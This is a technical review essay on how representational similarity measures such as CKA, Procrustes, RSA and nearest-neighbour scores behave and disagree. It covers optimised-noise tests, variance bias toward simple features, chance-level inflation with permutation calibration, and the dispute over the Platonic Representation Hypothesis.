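Cloos and colleagues show that similarity measures disagree in the kind of comparison neuroscientists make. They used recordings from two experiments in which monkeys watched a field of coloured moving dots. A cue told the monkey whether to judge the dots' colour (red or green) or their direction of motion (left or right), and the monkey answered with an eye movement. One experiment recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the other from the frontal eye field, a region involved in directing the eyes. They also trained recurrent neural networks, which process inputs step by step, on simplified versions of the same tasks. The networks used three types of architecture and three types of function for turning a unit's input into its output.

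The choice of measure changed which networks scored as most similar to the recordings. It also changed whether the networks scored above one or both of the baselines that Cloos and colleagues used to judge how good the match was. For the first baseline, they split the recorded neurons into two groups and compared the groups with each other. A network that reaches this score is as similar to the neurons as other neurons from the same area are. For the second, they averaged the recordings over all trials and conditions, which keeps each neuron's typical time course but removes everything specific to the stimulus or the choice. A network that scores below this baseline matches the recordings less well than an average that contains no task information.

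In this single experiment, changing the measure reversed both the ranking and the verdict. The experiment doesn't show which measure was right, because nobody knows independently which of these networks is most like the monkey. To test the measures, Cloos and colleagues needed data whose contents they could control.

### Turning noise into a high score

They started with random noise in a table of the same shape as a recording. All the similarity measures they used are differentiable, so they could calculate how a small change in each number would affect the score. They used this to adjust the noise step by step until its similarity score with the recording was close to 1. Along the way, they tested how well a linear classifier could read the task variable from the adjusted noise. If a high score guaranteed that the important information was present, the classifier should have done as well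 on the optimised noise as on the real recording.

They did this with five recordings: the two above, and others from the motor cortex during reaching, the inferior temporal cortex (a high-level visual area) during object viewing, and two early visual areas during texture viewing. On the frontal eye field data, the variable to decode was whether the monkey had been told to attend to colour or motion. Optimising CKA brought the score close to its maximum, but the classifier never became as accurate as it was on the real neurons. The same happened with linear regression without a penalty or held-out data. Ridge regression with held-out data also failed at some penalty strengths.

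The variance formula is an obvious explanation for CKA, and there is probably a second one for the plain regression. The frontal eye field dataset has 278 columns and 462 rows, and pure noise of that shape would "predict" about 60% of the variance before any optimisation.

Cloos and colleagues also looked for a score that could count as good. For each measure and dataset, they recorded the score at which the classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the real data. On the prefrontal recording, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. It also varied between datasets for the same measure. They rescale the angular Procrustes distance so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. On that scale, a score of 0.5 might be good enough for the prefrontal recording, but the score had to be above 0.8 for the frontal eye field data.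 It therefore isn't safe to apply a threshold from one paper to another paper's data, even if both use the same measure.

Under every measure, the noise reproduced the recording's first principal component first. Smaller components followed at moderate scores with angular Procrustes, but with CKA they appeared only when the score was already very high. In a two-dimensional test dataset, this difference vanished when both components had equal variance and grew as the second became smaller. Random numbers with the same variance spectrum as the recordings were enough to predict quite accurately the score at which each component would appear. So the spectrum largely determines how high a score must be before a given component is present, regardless of what the neurons encode. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) had similarly found, by deleting components in trained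 networks, that CKA responds mainly to the top ones.

Part of angular Procrustes's sensitivity comes from the arccos, which is very steep near a perfect match. Suppose one component of a system has 99% of the variance, another has 1%, and noise replaces the second.

| Score | After losing the component with 1% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 |
| Angular CKA, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.99 |
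| NBS | 0.99 |
| Angular Procrustes, rescaled in the same way | 0.91 |

The arccos makes a small loss visible to someone reading the number. Reporting angular CKA instead of CKA is about the cheapest improvement available.

These experiments have two limitations. The path from noise to a high score depends on the optimisation method as well as the measure, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. Also, nobody builds a model by optimising its CKA with a brain recording, so the optimised datasets show what is possible at a high score, which may be rare in practice. Oddly, the task variable was easier to decode from some of these datasets than from the real neurons. The recordings' small components might have been just noise, but removing them did not explain the difference.

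### When one high score guarantees another

Cloos and colleagues tested how tightly two measures constrain each other by choosing a target score for each, such as 0.9 and 0.3, and optimising a synthetic dataset to get as close to both as possible. They repeated this for many pairs of targets to map which combinations can occur. On the frontal eye field recording, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

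The second half of this result follows directly from the formulas, and candidate A is an example, with a CKA of 0.92 and an NBS of 0.53. The first half, that a high Procrustes score implies a high CKA, does not hold in general. Suppose one component has 10% of the variance and 900 equal components share the rest. Replacing the first with noise leaves NBS at 0.90 but lowers CKA to 0.08, because that one component has most of the squared variance. This requires a very long tail of small components, and the frontal eye field data had only 278 components in all. With that many components, and for damage of the kind described here, an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 means CKA must be at least about 0.96. Cloos and colleagues showed the pattern for this one dataset, and it should hold for others of similar size when the Procrustes score is very high.

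*Contravariance Theory* seems to contradict the other half. It proves that a linear CKA very close to 1 does force a good Procrustes fit, once we allow a uniform rescaling. The proof has two main steps. CKA determines how far apart the two Gram matrices are after rescaling, because the squared distance between them is 2(1 − CKA) times the squared size of one of them. A standard inequality then limits the Procrustes misfit by the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the difference between the Gram matrices. That sum can be larger than the ordinary distance by a factor of up to √r, where r is the number of independent directions in which the two matrices differ. Dividing by the total variance gives

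squared misfit / total variance ≤ √( 2r(1 − CKA) / R )

Here R is the **participation ratio**, (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²), a measure of the effective number of dimensions. It equals the number of components when all have the same variance, and approaches 1 when a single component dominates. For the reference with one variance of 10 and nine of 1, it is 361/109 ≈ 3.3.

At CKA = 1 the right-hand side is zero and the fit must be perfect, but at a CKA of 0.92 the theorem still allows a very poor fit. Candidate A has a CKA of 100/109 and an r of 18 (nine lost directions and nine noise directions), so the theorem limits its misfit to 18/19, or 95% of the total variance. A's actual misfit equals this limit. It is about twice the 47% that was lost because it counts both the missing structure and the noise that replaced it.

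In this ten-dimensional example, CKA would have to be above 0.9992 to guarantee a misfit below 10%, allowing for the largest possible r of 20. For two layers of 1,000 units each and a participation ratio of 10, it would have to be above 0.99997. Because of the square root, halving the permitted misfit requires CKA to be four times closer to 1. *Contravariance Theory* also proves a faster rate for systems in which no component's variance falls below a fixed minimum, but the problem here comes from components with small variance. The proof and the experiments are compatible because "very close to 1" in the theorem means closer than most scores that people would call high.

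*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) provides the best evidence that the measures often agree in ordinary networks. It reports 12,459 comparisons between layers from 58 image-recognition models. For the fully connected networks, it compares CKA with the share of variance that one layer can reproduce from another using only a rotation and a uniform rescaling. With an exact rotation, this share is the square of NBS, so the test comes close to comparing CKA with Procrustes. CKA agreed very well with this share (R² = 0.937). RSA agreed with it almost as well (0.912), and SVCCA, which discards the small components, agreed less well (0.650).

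This correlation is a useful corrective to the worked examples, which were built to make the measures disagree. But it covers pairs of layers that range from nearly identical to very different, and over such a range two measures can correlate strongly and still rank two similar candidates in opposite orders. Almudévar and Ortega also did not test Transformers, some of which have the steepest spectra. It would be good to see the same comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

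### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

We can also interpret the squared variances in terms of what a linear readout can extract. Harvey and Lipshutz define a decoding task as a list of target values z, one for each input. For each system, they find the weights whose readout best matches the target, subject to a penalty. They then measure how well the two systems' readouts agree by taking their inner product. The choice of penalty determines which similarity measure this procedure gives.

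If only the size of the weights is penalised, the best readout is, up to a constant, Kz, the Gram matrix multiplied by the target. Along a principal component with variance λ, this multiplies the target by λ. When two systems share that component, both readouts contain the factor λ, so their inner product contains λ². Averaging the inner product over random tasks and normalising it gives exactly linear CKA.

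If the penalty is on the size of the output instead, the decoder compensates for each component's variance, so every shared component counts the same and the result is CCA (with squared correlations). Ridge regression penalises both. For a component with variance λ, it multiplies the target by λ/(λ + penalty), which is near 1 when λ is well above the penalty and near 0 when λ is well below it. The penalty in the corresponding measure, GULP, sets how small a component's variance can be before the measure mostly ignores it.

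An ordinary linear probe with a light penalty behaves much more like the CCA decoder than the CKA decoder. This is why silencing the size unit barely affected the CKA score, even though a probe for size went from perfect accuracy to chance. The decoder implicit in CKA would have produced only a faint signal for size before the unit was silenced, so losing that signal hardly affected the average.

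A similarity score always depends on an assumption about what the reader of the representation can do. In all of Almudévar and Ortega's comparisons, two layers looked at least as similar when the measure allowed any linear map as when it allowed only rotation and rescaling, and more similar when it allowed rotation and rescaling than when it allowed rotation alone.

Harvey and Lipshutz also connect decoding to Procrustes distance. They define a decoding distance as the typical difference between the two systems' readouts over random tasks. They prove that a small Procrustes distance implies a small decoding distance, provided both systems are first normalised in the same way, for example to a total variance of 1. The converse holds only if the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions, so that its participation ratio is low.

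Candidates A and B have nearly the same Procrustes distance from the reference with a large variance of 10 (0.97 and 1.03), but their decoding distances from it are 0.22 and 0.74. B's decoding distance is larger because its errors are concentrated in two directions that strongly affect the readouts, the lost component and the noise that replaced it. A's errors are spread evenly over 18 directions, each of which affects a random task only slightly.

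Harvey and Lipshutz present the bound as a formal version of Cloos and colleagues' finding that high Procrustes similarity implies high CKA. The bound supports a slightly different statement, because the decoding distance is an absolute quantity, whereas CKA also divides by the size of the Gram matrices, which can be tiny when the variance is spread over many components. In the example with 900 small components, the decoding distance is only 0.14, yet CKA is 0.08.

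### One task among many

An average over tasks can be high even when two systems disagree completely on most of them. Candidate A, which has a CKA of 0.92, is an example. For a target that follows the large component, the inner product of the two readouts is 10 × 10 = 100. For a target that follows any of the nine small components, it is 0, because A has only noise there. Two identical systems would score 1 on each of those nine targets, for a total of 109 across all ten. So A gets 100 out of 109 by agreeing on one of the ten tasks.

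The average also depends on how the random tasks are distributed. The average used here assumes that the target values of different inputs are uncorrelated, so a task that gives two photographs of the same dog opposite labels is as likely as one that gives them the same label. Most tasks of interest treat such similar inputs alike. Harvey and Lipshutz's general formula allows other distributions of tasks, which enter as a third matrix between the two Gram matrices. This matrix can also represent a single task.

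They also propose replacing the average with the best or worst case. The highest and lowest possible inner products among all targets of a fixed size are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X), which are easy to compute. For candidate A, the best case is 100 and the worst is 0.

The worst case needs adjustment before it suits a cautious user. When there are more inputs than components, there are always targets that neither system can decode. Both readouts are zero for those targets, so the worst case is 0 or lower, even for two identical systems. It can be negative when the two readouts point in opposite directions. A more useful version would consider only targets that the reference can decode, and would compare the direction of the readouts, not their size.

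With these changes, candidate A still has a worst case of 0. The perfect copy with an unrelated component of variance 20 has a worst case of 1, because that component doesn't affect any target the reference can decode. With the original large variance of 4, CKA gave the opposite ranking, with 0.64 for candidate A and 0.24 for the copy.

Even the adjusted version is probably too strict for real networks. Any two networks will differ in some minute component, so the worst case would be close to 0 for every pair. As a compromise, Harvey and Lipshutz suggest that future work use a fixed set of decoding targets suited to the comparison. The worst case over ten or twenty named properties is easy to interpret, and it gives a property with 1% of the variance as much weight as one with 50%. However, someone has to choose the properties in advance.

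## Why simple features take up more variance than complex ones

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on several features that all mattered equally for the output. Simple features usually ended up with much more variance than complex ones. Weighting features by variance can therefore give simple features more weight than their importance for the output justifies.

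### Two features, learned equally well

The first network has four hidden layers and receives a list of random zeros and ones. One of its two outputs must match a particular input, which is the easy feature. The other must indicate whether the sum of four other inputs is odd, which is the hard feature. The second feature is hard because changing any one of the four inputs always changes the answer, so no weighted sum of the inputs can predict it. The remaining inputs are irrelevant.

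The two features are statistically independent, and each is present in half of the inputs. The trained network computes both correctly on new inputs. Each output is computed from a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, so the two features have the same role by that layer.

Lampinen and colleagues measured a feature's variance by predicting each unit's activity from the feature's value, the reverse of what a probe does, and calculating what share of the layer's total variance these predictions captured. This share was over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results for neuroscientists.

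The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards. It grew especially fast while the network was getting better at the hard feature, so learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant.

Features present in 10% of the inputs also had less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because networks learn rare features later, but arithmetic probably explains part of the gap. If a feature's presence shifts the activity by a fixed amount, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it. This product is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. When Transformers had to output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally had more variance too.

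### What principal components and RSA miss

A plot of the network's first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature has no visible effect, so someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just these two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. Other maps built from leading components, including maps of a language model's character, could miss hard features in the same way.

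RSA has a similar problem. Suppose a layer contains only the two features, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. The squared distance between two inputs is then proportional to 10 if they differ only in the easy feature, 1 if they differ only in the hard feature, and 11 if they differ in both. We can compare this layer with one that contains only the easy feature and another that contains only the hard feature.

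| Measure | Similarity to the easy-only layer | Similarity to the hard-only layer |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (Pearson, squared distances) | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| NBS | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The two-feature layer shares exactly one feature with each of the other layers, but it scores as nearly identical to the easy-only layer on every measure.

Trained networks showed the same pattern. In RSA, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to those trained on the easy task alone and very different from those trained on the hard task alone. Networks trained on the same hard task from different random starts did not look particularly alike, which the arithmetic above doesn't predict. When the training included several features, networks with only hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks that computed easy features from the same inputs.

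This is a problem for the noise ceiling, a common standard in neuroscience. Researchers often measure how well one individual's brain activity predicts another's and treat that score as the best a model could achieve. In this experiment, the networks with easy features matched the networks with hard features better than the networks with hard features matched each other. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without being able to do the task.

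### Why the hard feature gets less variance

Simple features take up more variance partly because networks tend to learn them first, and features learned first tend to keep more of the variance.

A network can also compute a complex feature in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could use one unit that responds if either input is 1 (OR) and another that responds if both are 1 (AND), then subtract AND from OR. Or it could use one unit that responds if only the first input is 1 and another that responds if only the second is 1, then add them.

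| Inputs | XOR | Network 1: OR | Network 1: AND | Network 2: only first | Network 2: only second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks compute XOR, but network 1 responds identically to the two middle inputs, and network 2 responds identically to the first and last. Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so even a nonlinear map couldn't recover one network's responses from the other's. RSA between them is −1, the lowest possible score. Linear CKA is 0.20, NBS is 0.33 and CCA is 0.50. CCA is the highest because it finds the one direction they share, which is XOR, and gives it half the weight.

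The same example shows how a complex feature can explain less variance than a simple one. Both networks compute only XOR, yet the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in each. The other two thirds comes from differences between inputs that have the same XOR value. If a network instead copied one input into both units, that input would explain all the variance.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the two causes separately and together. To test learning order, they trained a network on the hard feature until it had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance. To test the second cause, they gave every possible combination of the relevant inputs its own label (16 combinations for four inputs) and predicted the network's activity from these labels. This counts all the variance that depends on those inputs, however the network uses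 them. In the XOR example, it would raise the share from a third to 100%. When the network had learned both features at the same time, a large gap remained even with this wider count. The gap closed only when they both trained the hard feature first and used the wider count, and in some cases the hard feature then had slightly more variance.

The wider count favors the hard feature because it includes any variance related to the four inputs, whether or not the network uses it. Even in an untrained network, this count gives the hard feature a higher share than the easy feature has. So the experiment shows that the two causes together are enough to account for the gap, but it may overstate how much variance the hard computation occupies.

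In some networks, complex features take up more variance than simple ones. When ordinary convolutional networks were trained to classify objects by colour, texture and shape, colour took up the most variance and was the easiest to learn. In ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, shape took up the most, although it was the slowest to learn. The hard feature also took up slightly more variance by the end of training in the small networks when they were trained with Adam, a common training method, and moderate dropout, which randomly silences units during training. Researchers therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that complex features always take up less variance.

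### Computing on encrypted data

A weighted sum of the units gives the hard feature's value, so anyone who knows to look for the feature can find it easily. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that the mismatch between what a system computes and the patterns visible in it can be much larger. Ordinary encryption turns data into a code that is unreadable without a key. Homomorphic encryption also allows calculations on the coded data, and decoding the result gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the original data.

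A simplified version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this is possible. The key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encode a 0 or a 1, we add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to it. One copy of 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another might become 1 + 4 + 1,212 = 1,217. To decode a number, we divide it by 101 and look at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

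Adding the two codes gives 1,931, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, as 1 + 1 should be. Multiplying them gives 868,938, which leaves a remainder of 35. This is odd, as 1 × 1 should be. Additions and multiplications are enough to build any calculation on zeros and ones, although a real scheme needs extra steps to stop the random part from growing until it spoils the answer.

A system that worked like this could compute the hard feature by adding four encoded inputs. But 714 and 1,217 look no more alike than the codes for a 0 and a 1 would. Two such systems with different keys would run the same program but show unrelated activity, so a similarity measure would detect no similarity between them, and a linear probe couldn't decode anything from either. A low similarity score therefore can't rule out a shared computation, though this example is weak evidence about how often trained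 networks work this way. Computing on encrypted data is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such computational demands may push brains and networks towards simpler formats.

### Is it a bias?

It is debatable whether "bias" is the right word, because the two features require different computations and their difference in variance has real effects. Lampinen and colleagues showed this by shifting the layer's activity along the direction that separates the two values of a feature. A large enough shift flipped the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing its answer for the other, which confirms that the network uses both directions. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift. This is consistent with its lower variance, since a feature with a tenth of the variance has its two values about three times closer together (√10 ≈ 3.2).

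They also trained new classifiers on the finished layer, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. So variance does indicate how robust a feature is to disturbance and which features a later learner will rely on. Lampinen and colleagues accept this, and say the bias lies in the conclusions researchers draw about what a system computes. I think they are right, because although a variance-weighted score is good evidence of which features dominate a layer, it doesn't reliably rule out the presence of others.

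If researchers know which features to look for, as they did here, they can also find weak ones by intervening on them or by training a probe for each. In practice, they often choose what to intervene on by first running a principal component analysis or a regression, which may miss the weak features. A strong intervention on one feature can also override other mechanisms and make that feature look like the only cause of the behaviour.

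Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, offer a way to search for features without listing them first. Their method splits a table of similarities between inputs into separate dimensions and gives every input a score of zero or more on each. A researcher can then test a hypothesis, such as "this system distinguishes animals from objects", against the one dimension that fits it best. In simulations, the method found dimensions with little variance, which RSA rarely detected. However, it recovered dimensions less accurately when they were diffuse and overlapping, and a network may well represent complex features this way.

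Ignoring variance, as CCA does, would create the opposite problem. The small network has only two outputs, so at most two of the 64 directions in its last hidden layer can affect them.

### Variance and function in language models

These networks are tiny, and language models may behave differently. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured how much of a layer's activity six language models need in order to predict the next word. In the final layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, two of the 768 directions carry 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along both of them, while keeping the average activity, did almost no damage. Keeping only the 32 leading components, which have 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity from 29 to 269. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

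Quemy also pushed the activity by the same small amount in different directions and measured how far the predictions moved. The directions with the most variance moved them by only 0.12 nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions, while random directions moved them by 0.56. Directions selected for their effect on the output moved them the most, as expected, by 6.0 nats.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports much the same result in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping only the eight components that held about 95% of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. In Mistral 7B, the 128 leading components of a layer overlapped by 4% with the 128 directions that best predicted the final layer's activity. By comparison, two random sets of 128 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 3%.

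The cause in language models seems to differ from the one in the small networks, though. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces the dominant direction to massive activations, which are huge values in a few units at a few positions in the text, often the first. Early layers produce these values, which give attention in later layers a default target. In the middle layers of ten models, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Because this component isn't a simple feature of the text, the results confirm that variance is a poor guide to importance but don't show that complexity is the reason.

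Such a direction can make a poor result look excellent. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few learned features at a time. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

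*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example of a part of a model's activity that has little of the variance but a large effect on the model's answers. For each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's model Claude, they found the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. At any moment, a combination of a few of these directions accounts for at most 10% of the activity's variance. They then split the model's representation of a concept into the part that such a combination can reproduce, which has 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced one of the two parts with the matching part of another concept's representation. The new concept was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when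 they replaced the small part and in 5% when they replaced the rest, even though they scaled both changes to the same size.

The method favours this result because it selects directions by their effect on the model's output. A more convincing test uses questions that require silent reasoning. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the small part of such an intermediate concept changed the final answer to match in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on questions like this to near zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests. The effect may be weaker in other models. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the open model Qwen still got 64% of its answers right after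 a similar removal of ten directions, compared with 97% in a control.

Features that matter for a model's behaviour can also have a lot of variance. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that components describing which character a model is playing account for 19–34% of the variance in its responses. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Quemy found that the 32 highest-variance components preserved the model's predictions about as well as 32 directions chosen for their effect on the output. Neither set preserved them well, because all six models tested needed 70–90% of a layer's directions to come within 5% of their normal perplexity.

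None of these studies compares easy and hard features that a language model uses equally, the comparison that made the original experiment clear. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes closer by studying when a model can recall a fact in one language after learning it in another. It argues that the language of a text will dominate the representation if the language is easy to recognise and useful for prediction, as we would expect from the results on small networks. But recall across languages fails when the representation separates the languages strongly, so in this case the feature with the most variance has a large effect on what the model can do.

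## Chance similarity in wide and deep models, and the dispute over convergence

Two unrelated layers can still get a high similarity score. This chance score depends on the measure, the number of units and the number of inputs, so comparing small models with large ones can show a trend caused entirely by their size. In 2026 several groups argued over whether this explains the best-known evidence that models are converging.

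### Why unrelated layers look alike

Suppose two layers, each with 4,096 units, respond to 1,024 inputs with noise. Every unit has a variance of 1 and is independent of the others in both layers. Linear CKA between the layers is about 0.80, even though they have nothing in common.

The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. Here a diagonal entry is a sum of 4,096 squares, so it is about 4,096. Any other entry is a sum of 4,096 products with random signs, which mostly cancel, and its typical size is only 64. Although there are about a thousand times as many entries off the diagonal as on it, the diagonal has 80% of the sum of squares. In CKA's sum of products, the diagonal terms are large and positive whatever the layers represent, while the others mostly cancel out. The score is therefore roughly the diagonal's share of the total. For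 d units and n inputs, this is

chance CKA ≈ (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With 256 units instead of 4,096, the similarity would be 0.20. Random points in a space with many more dimensions than points are all almost equally far apart, so any two such arrangements match.

CKA also comes out too high for layers that do have something in common. Suppose CKA between two such layers would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, it comes out at about 0.85. At these sizes, scores range from 0.80 for unrelated layers to 1 for identical ones, and Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple model of a shared signal that this range shrinks to zero as the layers get wider.

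Real layers are usually less extreme than this noise, because their variance is unequal. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA when the inputs of one system are paired at random with those of the other:

average chance CKA = √(R_X × R_Y) / (n − 1)

R is the participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, from the section on variance. The noise layers have an R of about 819, because 1,024 inputs are too few to reveal 4,096 equal directions, and this R again gives a chance score of 0.80. A layer with 90% of its variance in one component has an R of about 1.2 and a chance score of about 0.001. So subtracting 0.80 from every score of a 4,096-unit model would be a mistake.

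Other measures have different chance baselines. Two random lists of k neighbours, drawn from the same n − 1 inputs, share on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of their entries. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.01, however wide the layers are. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, Procrustes scores rose with width, as CKA scores did. CCA scores were highest when the number of units was close to the number of inputs, and RSA scores stayed near zero.

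### Picking the best layer pair

Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond. They often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 scores to choose from, and two with 32 layers give 1,024. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Deeper models can therefore look more alike just because they offer more chances of a lucky match. (The next section has measurements of this effect in speech models.)

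This kind of luck has little effect when there are many inputs. By Shi and colleagues' formulas, a CKA score corrected for its chance average has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs, so choosing the luckiest of a thousand layer pairs would add about 0.01. Searching over layers distorts the result more when the layers have different chance levels, because it favours those with the highest effective dimension. If larger models also have wider layers, both effects raise their similarity scores.

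### Debiasing and permutation calibration

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, one remedy is to leave it out. **Debiased CKA** sets the diagonal of both Gram matrices to zero and computes their overlap as

overlap(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + S(K)S(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(KL) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

where S adds up all the entries of a matrix. The first term is the sum of products of matching entries, and the other two replace the usual centring, which would put values back on the diagonal. Dividing by √(overlap(K, K) × overlap(L, L)) gives the score. Its average for randomly paired inputs is exactly zero, and it can be slightly negative.

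This correction can reverse a conclusion. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same photographs. With ordinary CKA, the recordings resembled both networks, increasingly so in later layers. The researchers then shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong photograph. The scores for magnetic recordings (MEG) did not change, and those for brain scans (fMRI) fell only slightly. With debiased CKA, the fMRI scans kept a small positive score, but the MEG recordings did not.

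Debiased CKA corrects only one measure, and it doesn't correct for a search over layers. Gröger and colleagues' permutation calibration works for any measure with a known maximum, and for any way of combining layers:

1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best layer pair.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its response to a photograph of a cat might now stand beside the other model's response to a caption about a train. The geometry inside each model stays the same.
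3. Repeat the whole computation on the shuffled data, search included, and record the result. Do this a few hundred times with new shuffles.
4. Sort all the results together with the original score and find the value that only 5% of them exceed. This is the threshold.
5. Report (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

In the example above, a measured CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, the value that unlimited inputs would have given.

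Step 2 has to use the same shuffle for every layer of the model. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so a shuffle that happens to pair cats with cats raises the scores of many layer pairs at once. If each layer were shuffled separately, each would have an independent chance of a lucky pairing. The best shuffled score would then tend to be too high, and the threshold could hide real similarity. A single shuffle is also needed to guarantee that two unrelated models exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds because, for unrelated models, the true pairing is no different from any of the shuffled ones, and the true pairing is the same for all layers.

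Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result still gives deeper models higher scores, as Gröger and colleagues found with simulated models that had nothing in common. The guarantee also fails when inputs come in groups, such as several frames of one video, unless the shuffling accounts for the groups. The test is also easy to pass, because it rules out only the absence of any relationship.

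### Scores based on order alone

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) avoids the moving baseline because it uses only the order of distances, not their sizes. Its **Triplet Similarity Index** is the share of all triplets of inputs A, B and C for which two systems agree on whether B or C is closer to A. The **Quadruplet Similarity Index** does the same for four inputs, comparing the distance from A to B with the distance from C to D. Unrelated systems agree half the time by chance, which gives a score of 0.5 regardless of their width or the number of inputs.

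These scores also limit the influence of outliers. If 1% of the inputs have incorrect activity, however wrong, the triplet score can change by at most 0.03, because about 97% of triplets contain none of those inputs. Assuming no ties, two systems get a perfect triplet score exactly when their neighbour lists match for every number of neighbours.

A fixed baseline does not remove the advantage of searching many layers. The inputs in most random triplets are also far apart, so two systems can agree on nearly all triplets and still disagree about each input's closest neighbours. The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis centres on this difference between coarse and fine agreement.

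### The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues based their 2024 hypothesis largely on one experiment. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then computed the mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score for the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with the vision models, although they had not been trained on images. The researchers found only a weak trend with CKA, which is why they preferred the neighbour score.

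Gröger and colleagues repeated this with all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. The layers had between about a fifth and eight times as many units as there were inputs, so the chance level of CKA could vary a great deal. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's rank in ability, before and after permutation calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, before | After |
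|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual 100-nearest-neighbour score | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, only the neighbour scores still rose clearly with ability, which is the trend reversal mentioned in the first section. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both neighbour scores and overall geometry, so the dispute is about whether similarity grows with ability. Comparisons of language models with video models showed the same pattern.

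Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on a common overall geometry. They call this the **Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis**, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things, and present it as a weaker version of the Platonic one. It is weaker because models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours, but models can have the same neighbours without having the same geometry.

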